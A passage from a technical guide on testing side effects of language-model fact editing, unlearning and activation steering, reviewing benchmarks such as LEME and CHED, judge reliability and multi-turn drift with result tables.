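Uncertainty rose in every combination of model, dataset and method. For the least-squares methods, the increase ranged from 12% to 86%.

It is less clear that the rise in uncertainty reveals hidden damage, because uncertainty also rose by 16% to 79% with IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Some of the increase may reflect the conflict between a new fact and what the model learned in training. Gu and colleagues don't report how much $\Delta U$ varies between two runs of the test on an unedited model.

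The measure was compared with human judgements on 20 questions and related probes, scored from 0 to 5. $\Delta U$ was 0.35 for AlphaEdit, 0.43 for MEMIT and 0.54 for ROME, while the average human scores fell by 0.43, 0.68 and 0.60 points. The two roughly agree, but the comparison covers only three methods, and ROME's answers had scored lower than the others even before editing. The test is an easy way to find edits that hold for one wording and fail for another, but it can't replace prompts about other facts.

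### A prompt plan for one edit

Suppose a tester wants to check an edit that moves the Louvre to London. A reasonable set of prompts would be:

| Group | Example | Should the answer change? | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings of the edit | "Which city is home to the Louvre?" | Yes | 6, with 5 answers each |
| Consequences | "Which country is the Louvre in?" | Yes | 10 |
| Same subject | "Who designed the Louvre's glass pyramid?" | No | 40 |
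| Same relation | "The Prado is in" | No | 40 |
| Same relation, after the edited statement | "The Louvre is in London. The Prado is in" | No | 40 |
| Old or new answer | "The Eiffel Tower is in", "Big Ben is in" | No | 40, half for each city |
| Shared words | "What is a louvre door?" | No | 20 |
| Growing distance | French museums, then European art, and so on out to chemistry | No | 100, in five bands |
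| Random text | Extracts from books and web pages | No | 200 |
| Ordinary use | "Help me write a cover letter" | No | 100 |
| Benchmarks | Three general benchmarks | No | 600, 200 from each |

The six rewordings follow Gu and colleagues, and the 20 prompts for each city and 200 questions from each benchmark follow *Output Vector Editing*. The other counts are judgements, and detecting the smallest change that matters may require larger ones. The prompts that begin with the edited statement are based on the idea behind CounterFact+.

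The tester should first run all the prompts on the unedited model, then score right-or-wrong questions only if that model answered them correctly. The tester can measure KL divergence on all the prompts.

Each group should have its own result. If the edit broke half of the same-subject answers and nothing else, the overall failure rate would be 1.7% (20 of the 1,180 prompts whose answers should stay the same), and most of the benchmark questions would have nothing to do with the Louvre.

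For unlearning, the same-subject and growing-distance groups should get a larger share of the prompts, because the forgotten material usually covers many facts and its boundary is harder to draw. For a steering vector, the nearest prompts are about related behaviours instead of related facts. Forecasts of steering side effects can help in choosing these prompts.

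## Testing long answers

Most prompts in the Louvre plan call for answers of only a few words. To find damage that appears in longer text, a tester has the unedited and edited models write full answers to the same prompts, then scores both sets for accuracy, self-contradiction, topic drift, repetition and failure to stop. Long answers have exposed serious failures in models that did almost perfectly on short tests, but some of the scores for long answers are barely more reliable than guessing.

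### Collecting and scoring the answers

Both models should have the same instructions, length limit and decoding settings (the rules for picking each token), because these can change the result. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) found that answers scored much worse when the most likely token was always chosen than when tokens were sampled randomly. The safest choice is to use the settings users will have and collect several answers to each prompt. Some systems add a repetition penalty, which discourages the model from reusing words and can hide a tendency to get stuck repeating text. A tester should turn it off unless users will have it too.

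The length limit should be well above the unedited model's longest answer. If the limit is 50 tokens, an answer that would have ended at 60 tokens looks the same as one that would never have ended.

It also helps to collect a second set of answers from the unedited model, to find the noise floor for each of these scores:

| Score | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Facts to check, and a judge or classifier | A vague answer contains few errors |
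| Self-contradiction | A judge that compares statements within and between answers | A consistent answer can be consistently wrong, and people disagree about what counts |
| Topic drift | The question and a judge | An answer can keep the right name but describe somebody else |
| Repetition | Only the text | Garbled text can be varied, and good lists and code repeat themselves |
| Failure to stop | A high length limit | The unedited model may run on too |

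Counting shared words is a poor way to check facts. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris." The correct answer "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.50 on ROUGE-L, while the wrong answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83.

### Articles about linked subjects

Rosati and colleagues designed LEME (long-form evaluation of model editing), a test that uses pairs of prompts. If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, one prompt asks for an article about the tower and the other for an article about the Champ de Mars, the park where it stands. Both prompts list properties to cover, such as the country, but don't give their values. The researchers searched Wikidata for the subject most closely linked to each edited subject, and built 7,389 pairs from CounterFact and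 ZsRE.

Comparing two generated articles can reveal contradictions that neither contains on its own. After a MEMIT edit changed the French writer Paul Guimard's birthplace to Russia, Llama 2 wrote an article about a cosplayer of that name born in Russia in 1985. Its article about the author Benoîte Groult still described Guimard as one of her literary friends.

LEME scores the articles in two ways. The first is a survey of nine statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They cover whether each article fits the new fact, keeps the old facts, stays on topic and reads naturally, and whether the articles contradict themselves or each other. The second is a classifier that takes an article and one claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889", and labels the article as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither.

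Student volunteers used the survey to rate articles by unedited Llama 2 7B chat, by the same model after ROME edits, and by the researchers, who wrote as if each edit were true. The researchers' articles scored highest. The ROME articles scored below the unedited model's on almost every measure other than whether they included the new fact and stayed on topic.

Rosati and colleagues then trained a smaller model to fill in the survey and used it to compare five editing methods. MEND uses a separate network to predict the weight changes, and IKE puts the new fact in the prompt. These are the results for CounterFact edits to Llama 2 7B chat, alongside the methods' scores on standard short tests. The article scores are average ratings out of 7 for the article about the edited subject, except naturalness, which covers both articles.

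| Method | Short test: edit success (%) | Short test: locality (%) | Article: new fact | Article: old facts | Articles: naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.2 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 31 | 73 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| MEND | 49 | 92 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| IKE | 22 | 52 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| ROME | 97 | 94 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| MEMIT | 98 | 96 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 6.2 |

MEMIT had the best locality in the short tests, but its rating for old facts fell from 4.0 to 1.6, while the rating for IKE, which had the worst locality, barely fell.

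MEND and IKE kept the old facts here partly because they barely made the edit. The false edits from ZsRE allow a fairer comparison, since the articles stated the new fact about equally well with IKE and ROME (5.4 and 5.3). The rating for old facts was 2.9 with IKE and 1.9 with ROME, compared with 3.2 for the unedited model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT cause more "factual drift" than the other methods, but on Llama 2, plain fine-tuning did about as badly.

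Some of this drift should follow from the edit. Under the survey's instructions, raters mark an article down if it moves the tower to Rome, because that contradicts the old fact that it is in France. The human writers accepted the edits and still scored well for old facts, but they had the facts in front of them.

Across individual edits, the long-form and short-form scores were barely correlated. The rating for the new fact had rank correlations of 0.10 to 0.17 with the four standard short-form scores. For the ratings for old facts and self-contradiction, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.05.

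Factors other than length explain some of this. Short locality prompts are mostly about other subjects, while half of LEME's articles are about the edited subject, where Takahashi and colleagues found that ROME does the most damage. Many of the short locality scores are also close to 100%, which leaves little variation to correlate with other scores. The self-contradiction ratings are too noisy to correlate strongly with any other score.

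The researchers also read 200 of the worst-rated articles. In one, an actor's name changed from Delon to Deloy and then to Deloyg. In another, an edit moved Milan to Japan, and the article went on to describe Tokyo. Another described an iPod as "created by Nintendo" and, in the next sentence, as an Apple product. Because the researchers chose the worst articles, these examples don't show how often such errors occur. Pope and colleagues found a subtler drift of topic after ten edits.

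Later studies with similar aims have built their own tests. Singh and colleagues do not cite LEME. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does not cite it either, although it examines what happens after many successive edits, a question LEME left open.

### How teacher forcing inflates edit success

Yang and colleagues mainly measured edit success, but the shortcuts they found also affect locality scores. They collected questions that a model had answered wrongly, used an edit to insert the right answer, and asked again. With free generation, six methods averaged 38.5% success on Llama 2 7B chat, compared with about 96% under the usual editing protocol. Success on ZsRE also fell to 43.8% under the new protocol, so harder questions were not the main reason for the drop.

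Teacher forcing corrects each wrong token before the next prediction. It also supplies the answer's length, because scoring stops where the target ends. If the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would repeat the name endlessly still gets a perfect score.

Yang and colleagues changed one part of the protocol at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row of this table includes the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while GRACE and WISE store edits in separate modules and leave the original weights unchanged.

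| Protocol: edit success (%) | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual protocol | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add "Please answer the question" | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Let the model generate freely | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Use a model judge instead of token match | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

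For every method except GRACE, the largest drop comes when the model has to stop by itself. Some answers repeat the target, which the judge is instructed to mark as wrong. Others go on to add errors. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The usual protocol would have scored only "April 1st".

A correct answer that never ends might be a failed edit, a side effect, or a behavior the model already had. To tell these apart, a tester needs to know how often the unedited model fails to stop when it answers similar questions correctly. Strong steering can also produce answers that never end.

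Yang and colleagues conclude that a single edit generally has little impact, which is true of most methods but not of FT-M. With free generation and edits from the new question set, ROME and MEMIT scored 92.0% and 88.1% for locality on unrelated questions, while FT-M scored 61.0%. FT-M's score fell to 13.8% with edits from CounterFact.

### A thousand edits in a row

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another without restoring the original weights. The results for Llama 2 7B chat were:

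| Method | Edit success, usual protocol (%) | Edit success, free generation (%) | Locality, usual protocol (%) | Locality, free generation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 97.3 | 53.1 | 42.0 | 7.2 |
| WISE | 80.2 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 18.4 |
| GRACE | 37.0 | 1.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 11.4 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 5.7 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Across three models, FT-M had an average success rate of 40.5% with free generation, and the other methods averaged about 3%. (Yang and colleagues give 9.3% for the others, but that figure matches the average with FT-M included.)

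The table shows why a tester should report edit success and side effects separately. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but made almost none of the edits. FT-M made about half of the edits and preserved almost none of the unrelated answers. Averaging success and locality would put GRACE well ahead, at 51% to FT-M's 30%.

Later edits can also undo earlier ones. When the researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama 3 8B in five batches of 20, success on the first batch started high and fell sharply as they added the others. A tester should therefore retest the first edits after making the last.

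### Multiple choice and open answers

Studies of unlearning usually take the shortcut of testing models with multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared 12 methods for removing hazardous biological knowledge. It tested the models' remaining abilities with multiple-choice benchmarks and with two benchmarks that require written answers, GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and IFEval (following instructions).

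The clearest contrast is between two methods, NPO and RMU. NPO trains a model to give the forgotten answers a lower probability than the unedited model does. RMU pushes the model's internal representations of the forgotten material towards a random vector. On Qwen2.5-14B, the scores were:

| Benchmark | Format | NPO (%) | RMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge (lower is better) | Multiple choice | 36 | 32 |
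| MMLU, general knowledge | Multiple choice | 72 | 76 |
| MathQA, mathematics | Multiple choice | 51 | 53 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | Written answer | 0 | 90 |
| IFEval, following instructions | Written answer | 14 | 45 |

The two models look almost equally capable on multiple-choice questions, but the NPO model could not solve any of the written mathematics problems. The table has no scores for unedited Qwen, so it doesn't show how much capability the RMU model lost.

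Multiple-choice tests sometimes do detect this kind of damage. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, the NPO model scored 46% on MMLU and the RMU model scored 60%.

To explain the gap, Fan and colleagues looked at the models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. On questions about the forgotten material, NPO pushed the logits for A, B, C and D down to similarly low values, well below those of meaningless tokens. RMU kept a pattern closer to the original and mainly changed the ranking of the four options. On one of these questions, both models wrongly chose D, but when they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate" and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone". The models were supposed to fail these questions, so the logits explain how NPO disrupts writing on the forgotten topic, while the evidence of wider damage comes from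 the mathematics scores.

A model can keep its multiple-choice score and lose the ability to answer. Suppose the unedited model gives the right option, B, a probability of 0.80 and gives 0.05 to each of A, C and D. The remaining 0.05 is spread over all other tokens. Unlearning then makes all four letters 100 times less likely. B is still the most likely of the four, so the multiple-choice score doesn't change, but the model now writes something else 99% of the time. The KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, with the unedited model first, would reveal this damage even at this single position, where it would be at least 4.2 nats.

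Singh and colleagues make the same objection to MMLU. They argue that choosing the most likely option favours models that no longer write fluently, and they keep MMLU mainly so that readers can compare their results with earlier work.

Scores for forgetting have a similar weakness. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to forget by gradient ascent. When asked about a fictitious author's parents, the model just repeated "always". Its probability, ROUGE and truth-ratio scores were all zero, which counts as perfect forgetting on those measures. Li and colleagues therefore added a model judge that rates how natural each answer is, from 0 to 5.

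### Repetition and win rates

Singh and colleagues propose two measures of written answers to use alongside MMLU. The first detects repetition by calculating the entropy of a text's two-word and three-word sequences, which is low when the same sequences keep recurring. It takes little compute and needs no judge.

The second is a pairwise win rate. Both models answer the same general requests, and a language model scores each answer from 1 to 10. The edited model wins if its answer has the higher score:

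$$\text{win rate}=\frac{\text{wins}+0.5\times\text{ties}}{\text{wins}+\text{losses}+\text{ties}}$$

A value of 0.5 means that the judge preferred each model's answers equally often. Singh and colleagues used both measures on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after it had unlearned facts about five historical events. Their own method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea".

| Method | MMLU (%) | Entropy score (higher means less repetition) | Win rate |
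|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 637 | 0.50 |
| JensUn | 57.7 | 625 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 49.6 | 618 | 0.37 |
| KL-based unlearning | 58.1 | 600 | 0.36 |
| NPO | 57.6 | 447 | 0.27 |
| Gradient Difference | 57.5 | 442 | 0.22 |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 57.7 | 101 | 0.10 |

JensUn and SimNPO have the same MMLU score, but the judge almost always preferred the unedited model's answers to SimNPO's. RMU has the lowest MMLU score in the table and the third-highest win rate.

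The entropy score detects a collapse as severe as SimNPO's but can miss milder damage. The score fell by only 6% with KL-based unlearning, although Singh and colleagues attribute much of that model's low win rate to answers that repeat a single token. An average over many answers can hide a minority that have collapsed, so a tester should also count the answers that contain loops.

High entropy does not mean that text is well written either, since a model that keeps changing the spelling of a name would score well for variety. When Rosati and colleagues compared a similar entropy measure with human ratings of naturalness, the correlation was −0.57, so raters tended to find more varied text less natural.

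The win rate covers more kinds of damage, but it measures the quality of the answers rather than whether they stayed the same. If an edit improved half of a model's answers and ruined the other half, the win rate would still be 0.5. A tester should look at wins, losses and ties separately, and at the largest losses first. With 300 requests, as in this table, the margin of error is up to about 0.06 in either direction, so JensUn's 0.48 is consistent with no loss of quality. With the 100 requests that Singh and colleagues used in some other tests, the margin is up to about 0.10.

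### How far to trust the judges

Almost all of these scores depend on somebody's judgement, and people agree much more about specific claims than about general qualities. Krippendorff's α measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. When Rosati and colleagues' annotators decided whether an article supported or contradicted a claim, α was about 0.65. For the survey it was 0.34, even after the researchers had replaced the least reliable raters. The figures for each topic in the survey, with those for the model they trained to fill it in, are:

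| Topic | Agreement between people (α) | Agreement between trained model and people (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the new fact | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Keeps the old facts | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Reads naturally | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Stays on topic | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| No contradiction between articles | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| No contradiction within an article | −0.02 | 0.12 |

People agreed no better than chance about whether an article contradicted itself, so LEME's ratings for self-contradiction can't support any conclusion. Its ratings for topic drift are not much more reliable.

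The trained model seems to agree with people more than they agree with each other, but this is partly because it learned from some of their ratings. The researchers report an overall α of 0.62 for a version trained on all of the human ratings and 0.45 for one trained on none. They also report that the model came within one point of the human rating 85% of the time. That is only 6 to 9 percentage points more often than Llama 2, which came that close 76% to 79% of the time even though its α was about zero.

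The classifier for individual claims is more reliable. It agreed with the human label 85% of the time on a held-out fifth of the data, with an α of 0.80. GPT-4, given eight examples, agreed 72% of the time.

Model judges also do well on short factual answers. Singh and colleagues had six people check 360 yes-or-no verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash on whether an answer was correct. They mostly accepted the verdicts, and all six agreed with each other on 96.7% of them. However, they could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement. Replacing the judge with a newer Gemini model changed the measured forgetting by at most one percentage point. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) later took the same approach, with paraphrased questions and a judge that assesses meaning.

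Fan and colleagues compared three automatic judges that checked whether an answer contained the fact targeted for unlearning. The judges found the fact in 62% to 72% of the unedited model's answers, but they ranked the main groups of unlearning methods in much the same way. The choice of judge therefore affects the exact percentages but not the large differences between methods. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would add useful evidence.

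None of this shows that the judge behind a win rate is reliable. Scoring two essays from 1 to 10 for helpfulness is much closer to LEME's survey than to checking a date. Before relying on a win rate, a tester should have people compare a sample of the pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer or what the judge decided. The tester should also show the judge every pair in both orders, since some judges favour whichever answer comes first. Including a few answers with a wrong date or a contradiction deliberately added will show whether the judge detects the kinds of harm that matter for the edit.

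Where possible, it is better to include tasks whose answers a simple program can check, such as the math problems in GSM8K. For articles, the most dependable approach is to break the text into individual claims and check each one.

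## Testing conversations of many turns

In a conversation, a model reads its earlier replies before it writes the next one. An edited model can therefore do well on single questions, even ones that need long answers, and still get worse as a conversation goes on. To check for this, a tester holds whole conversations with the unedited and edited models and scores each turn.

### How errors carry over

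Suppose a user is talking to the model that places the Louvre in London and asks it to plan a weekend around the *Mona Lisa*. The model suggests London. Five turns later, the user asks for a hotel nearby. The model's earlier answer is still in its context, so it may well recommend a London hotel even if the edit has no direct effect on questions about hotels.

Steering can also persist in a way that the transcript doesn't show. A language model stores two vectors, called a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer, and uses them to compute each new token. A steering vector added at one layer alters the keys and values in the layers above it, which then affect later tokens. The method in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) steers the reply solely by changing the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt. Ordinary steering adds the vector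 again at each new token, on top of a context it has already altered, so its effect can grow.

Small risks also repeat. If a model has a probability $p$ of giving a harmful reply at each turn, and the turns are independent, the probability of at least one harmful reply in $n$ turns is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, this is about 18% over 20 turns. If the unedited model's rate was 0.1%, its figure is 2%.

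Testers can't tell from a 1% failure rate on single prompts how often long conversations will go wrong, because that depends on how failures at different turns are related. If turns are independent, they can calculate the share of conversations that will contain a failure without testing any conversations. If all the failures come from the 1% of users who raise one particular subject, only 1% of conversations will contain any, however long they are. If one bad reply makes every later reply bad, the share of bad replies rises from 1% at the first turn to 18% at the twentieth.

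### Choosing the user and the history

The user's side can come from a script. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, sent the same 19 follow-up messages in every conversation. The messages suited any subject but made sense only in light of the earlier turns. A script makes two models easy to compare because both receive identical user messages. But the messages don't adapt to the model's replies, so a request for "more detail on that" may follow even a gibberish answer.

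Another language model can instead play the user, as in *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026). A simulated user can argue, follow up an error or change its mind. Its replies also vary, so two conversations with the same unedited model will soon differ. Liscio and colleagues used only one simulated user and acknowledge that real people may be less consistent or more persuasive.

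The tester also has to choose whether the model's earlier replies come from a fixed transcript or from the model itself. With a replayed history, both models continue the same transcript, which is teacher forcing at the level of turns. This isolates the effect of the edit, but the edited model never has to continue from its own mistakes. With self-written histories, each model continues from its own replies, but the tester can no longer tell whether a bad reply comes from the edit or from the conversation so far.

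### Swapping the histories

A swap test combines the two approaches. Both models hold their own conversations up to, say, turn 9. Then each model writes turn 10 twice, once after its own history and once after the other model's. This is a proposed design, not an established test, and the following failure rates are invented to show how it would work:

| Model writing turn 10 | After the unedited model's history | After the edited model's history |
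|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2% | 12% |
| Edited | 5% | 30% |

Let $S_{RH}$ be the failure rate when model $R$ replies after a history written by model $H$, with $U$ for unedited and $E$ for edited. The total effect splits into three parts:

$$S_{EE}-S_{UU}=\underbrace{(S_{EU}-S_{UU})}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{(S_{UE}-S_{UU})}_{\text{context}}+\underbrace{(S_{EE}-S_{EU}-S_{UE}+S_{UU})}_{\text{both together}}$$

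In the example, the edit directly adds 3 percentage points and the context adds 10. Another 15 points appear only when the edited model continues its own history. A test that replayed histories from the unedited model would have detected 3 of the 28 points.

The split also helps in deciding whether to restore the original model halfway through a conversation or start a new conversation. When most of the damage is in the context, restoring the model won't repair it, and the user is better off starting over.

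With a simulated user, the two histories differ in the user's messages as well as the model's, so the context effect includes the user's reactions. Scripting the user's messages avoids this. For steering, the swap transfers only the text, because the unedited model computes its own keys and values from the transcript. To isolate the effect of the stored activations, a tester could steer a model for nine turns, switch the vector off, and generate turn 10 twice, once with the stored keys and values and once with them recomputed from the text.

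### Loops in steered conversations

Xenos and colleagues ran the longest of these tests, with 20 turns per conversation. They steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts, including islands and pharmaceutical regulation, and held 30 conversations with each method. A model judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how clearly the concept appeared and, separately, on fluency. A reply passed if it scored at least 1.

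Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a standard method, steers along the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept. The researchers' own method, CCS, first removes the parts of that direction that other concepts share. Each cell gives the percentage of replies that passed, averaged over the first three turns and then the last three:

| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
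|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| CCS | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

With CAA, the concept score barely moved over the conversation, but fluency collapsed as the model fell into repetition loops. A test that measured only whether CAA's effect lasted would have missed this collapse. The unsteered model stayed fluent for all 20 turns, so the length of the conversation alone can't explain it. CCS also lost 15 points of fluency while its concept score rose.

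One reason may be that the researchers tuned every method's settings, including the steering strength, on the first turn. A strength that does little damage in one reply may be too high for a conversation of twenty replies.

Only the large differences in this table are convincing. With 30 conversations per method, the final gap between CCS (80%) and the system prompt (71%) could easily be chance. The fluency judge also receives only the reply, so a model that copied its previous answer word for word could still pass. Nobody scored whether replies stayed relevant to the user's request after the first turn, so the results leave out a side effect that users would certainly notice.

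Liscio and colleagues also found loops, and their results show how much can depend on the direction of steering. They held ten-turn conversations in which a model and a simulated user each favoured one side of a trade-off, either universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power, or self-direction against security. A judge that could see the conversation so far scored each reply from 0 to 100 for fluency and relevance. These are the averages for CAA when the user favoured the same value as the steering:

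| Model | No steering | Universalism | Power | Self-direction | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 84 | 86 | 61 | 88 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 25 | 85 | 91 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93 | 68 | 92 | 93 | 79 |

Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards self-direction did almost no harm, but steering it the opposite way, towards security, ruined most of the conversation. For universalism and power, the damaging direction differed between Qwen and Llama. A tester who plans to use a vector in both directions therefore has to test both on the model that users will get.

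A version of CAA that weakens the vector when the activations already point in the intended direction delayed the loops but did not prevent them. Liscio and colleagues also counted sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and this count followed the same pattern as the judge's scores. The count usefully supplements the repetition measures for single answers because it can detect a model that gives the same fluent reply turn after turn.

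### Effects that fade

Steering can also wear off. *DIAL* (2026) describes a small add-on network that steers a model at every token towards a written instruction, with adjustable strength. In its ten-turn test, Gemma-2-9B answered ten separate requests in one conversation while the network steered it towards a concept. A competing approach put the instruction in the user's first message. On a scale from 0 to 2, the concept scores were:

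| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Instruction in the first message | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

The unsteered model scored 0.16, so the written instruction had lost almost all its effect by turn 10. Repeating the instruction in every message kept the score at 1.27.

The researchers also tested each request on its own in a new conversation, a control that other conversation tests should copy. Over turns 2 to 10, DIAL scored 0.65 lower in the conversation than on the same requests asked alone, so the fading was not simply due to later requests being harder to combine with the concept. A likelier cause is that the network was trained only on single replies. When the researchers put one to four unrelated turns before half the training requests, most of the fading disappeared.

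*DIAL* also reports an overall score, which combines the concept with fluency and relevance to the request. It was 0.75 at turn 10 for the original version and at least 1.33 throughout for the retrained one. Because the score mixes the intended effect with two possible side effects, readers can't tell from it whether fluency or relevance changed.

The values that Liscio and colleagues studied often faded or reversed too. They tracked each value with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, and subtracted its score from the score for the opposite value. When a system prompt told Qwen3-14B to favour self-direction and the user favoured security, the difference started at 2.10 and fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn. When a system prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to favour power and the user agreed, the model moved towards power for three or four turns but had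 moved back to universalism by turn 7.

Some of this drift would have happened without steering. When Qwen talked to the same security-minded user with no system prompt, its score fell by 1.18 between the first and last turns, compared with 1.96 with the prompt. A tester who looked only at the steered conversations would attribute the whole drop to the steering, although most of it also occurred without the prompt. The probe is also a rough measure. Liscio and colleagues trained it on separate labelled texts, where its AUC was 0.82 to 0.84, and did not check its scores for conversations against human judgement.

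Prompted models stayed fluent while their values drifted, whereas models steered with CAA drifted less but were prone to loops. Loops are easy to find by reading a few transcripts, but drift is much easier to miss when the text is fluent.

### Divergence by turn

A tester can also measure, at each turn, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the next reply given the same history, with the unedited model first and the edited model second. By the chain rule, these per-turn values, averaged over histories from the unedited model, add up to the divergence for the whole conversation. The user's messages add nothing to the total, because a user responds to the same transcript in the same way whichever model wrote it.

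Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tracked a similar quantity over eight to ten turns. In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while a scripted user pressed for a chattier style. In another, the models played customers dealing with a shop or an airline. The divergence rose and fell but did not grow steadily. Reminding the models of their goal at two points in the customer task lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%.

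This is some evidence against the idea that conversations inevitably get worse. But it provides little evidence about the effects of edits, because Llama was compared with GPT-4.1, not with an earlier version of itself. The two models' responses already differ a great deal in the first turn, so a small drift could easily go undetected.

Dongre and colleagues go further and argue that something actively pulls the divergence back to a stable level. With $D_t$ as the divergence at turn $t$, they fitted

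$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t$$

and found that $b$ was always negative. But random noise around a fixed level gives $b=-1$ with no pull at all, since an ordinary value usually follows an unusually high one. Four of the six slopes were between −0.96 and −1.25. The steepest, −2.44, would describe a process that overshoots further at every turn, which is the opposite of settling down. Each fit seems to rest on only seven changes between turns, so the slopes are weak evidence either way.

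The noise floor is also unclear. An exact comparison of a model with itself should give a divergence of zero. Dongre and colleagues write that GPT-4.1 diverged from itself by less than 0.05, but their fit puts its stable level at 1.81.

Even a per-turn divergence that levels off can be a problem, because it adds up over the conversation. If an edited model differs from the original by a constant 0.05 nats per turn, the total after 20 turns is 1 nat. When the edited model is the first argument of the divergence, a harm could then rise, in the worst case, from 0.01% of conversations to 16%.

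### Edited facts in context

For fact edits, the closest evidence comes from tests that add a single sentence or challenge. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHED, a benchmark that adds a sentence before edit prompts from CounterFact. If an edit changes Michael Jordan from a basketball player to a soccer player, one added sentence mentions basketball and another mentions FIBA, basketball's governing body. The edit counts as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens include the new answer and leave out the old one.

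These are the success rates after 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, with the same test on the unedited model:

| Sentence before the prompt | Edited (%) | Unedited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 1.3 |
| Names the subject | 86.4 | 1.1 |
| Mentions something related to the old answer | 72.7 | 0.9 |
| Names the old answer | 46.4 | 0.4 |
| Names the new answer | 93.6 | 40.1 |

One ordinary sentence can halve the success rate. In the last row, the unedited model gave the "new" answer 40% of the time merely because the preceding sentence had mentioned it. So once an edited model has given its new answer in a conversation, later repetitions are partly due to the context, and the unedited half of a swap test would measure how much.

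MEMIT also succeeded less often when the sentence came in the user's message than when it was plain text before the prompt. In a separate comparison that scored only the next ten tokens, its success rate fell from 86.5% to 73.9% for sentences related to the old answer and from 92.4% to 87.4% for random sentences. CHED's sentences should therefore go in the user's message if the model is a chatbot.

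*Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an edited model keeps an inserted opinion when challenged. Its benchmark reverses the recorded positions of 261 public figures on political issues. The challenge states that the figure's real position is well documented and asks why the model is suggesting otherwise. A reply scores 0 if it abandons the inserted opinion, 1 if it states the opinion without consistent evidence, and 2 if it backs the opinion with evidence.

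This is still a single question, and it challenges a reply the model hasn't given. It would be more realistic to ask for the figure's position first and then challenge the model's answer. The edited models may be vulnerable to that. After a ROME edit, Mistral 7B stated that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, then cited a bill to ban assault weapons as evidence of her views. A user could base a challenge on either claim.

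### Checking for other damage during a conversation

Most of these studies test whether the intended effect lasts, and few test whether anything else got worse. Park and colleagues tested neighbouring facts, but only without the added sentences. Cao and colleagues asked about the same figure's other opinions and other figures' views on the same issue, but separately from the challenge. The fluency and coherence scores for steering come closest to measuring side effects across turns, but they don't cover facts, refusals or honesty.

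A tester can fill this gap by branching the conversation. After turns 1, 5, 10 and 20, the tester makes a copy, asks one question in the copy whose answer should not have changed, and deletes the copy. The main conversation continues as if nobody had asked, so the questions can't affect later turns. For the Louvre edit, they can come from the groups in the earlier prompt plan, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. Both models should also answer each question in a new conversation:

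| Right in a new conversation | Right at turn 10 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | Both models | No damage on this question |
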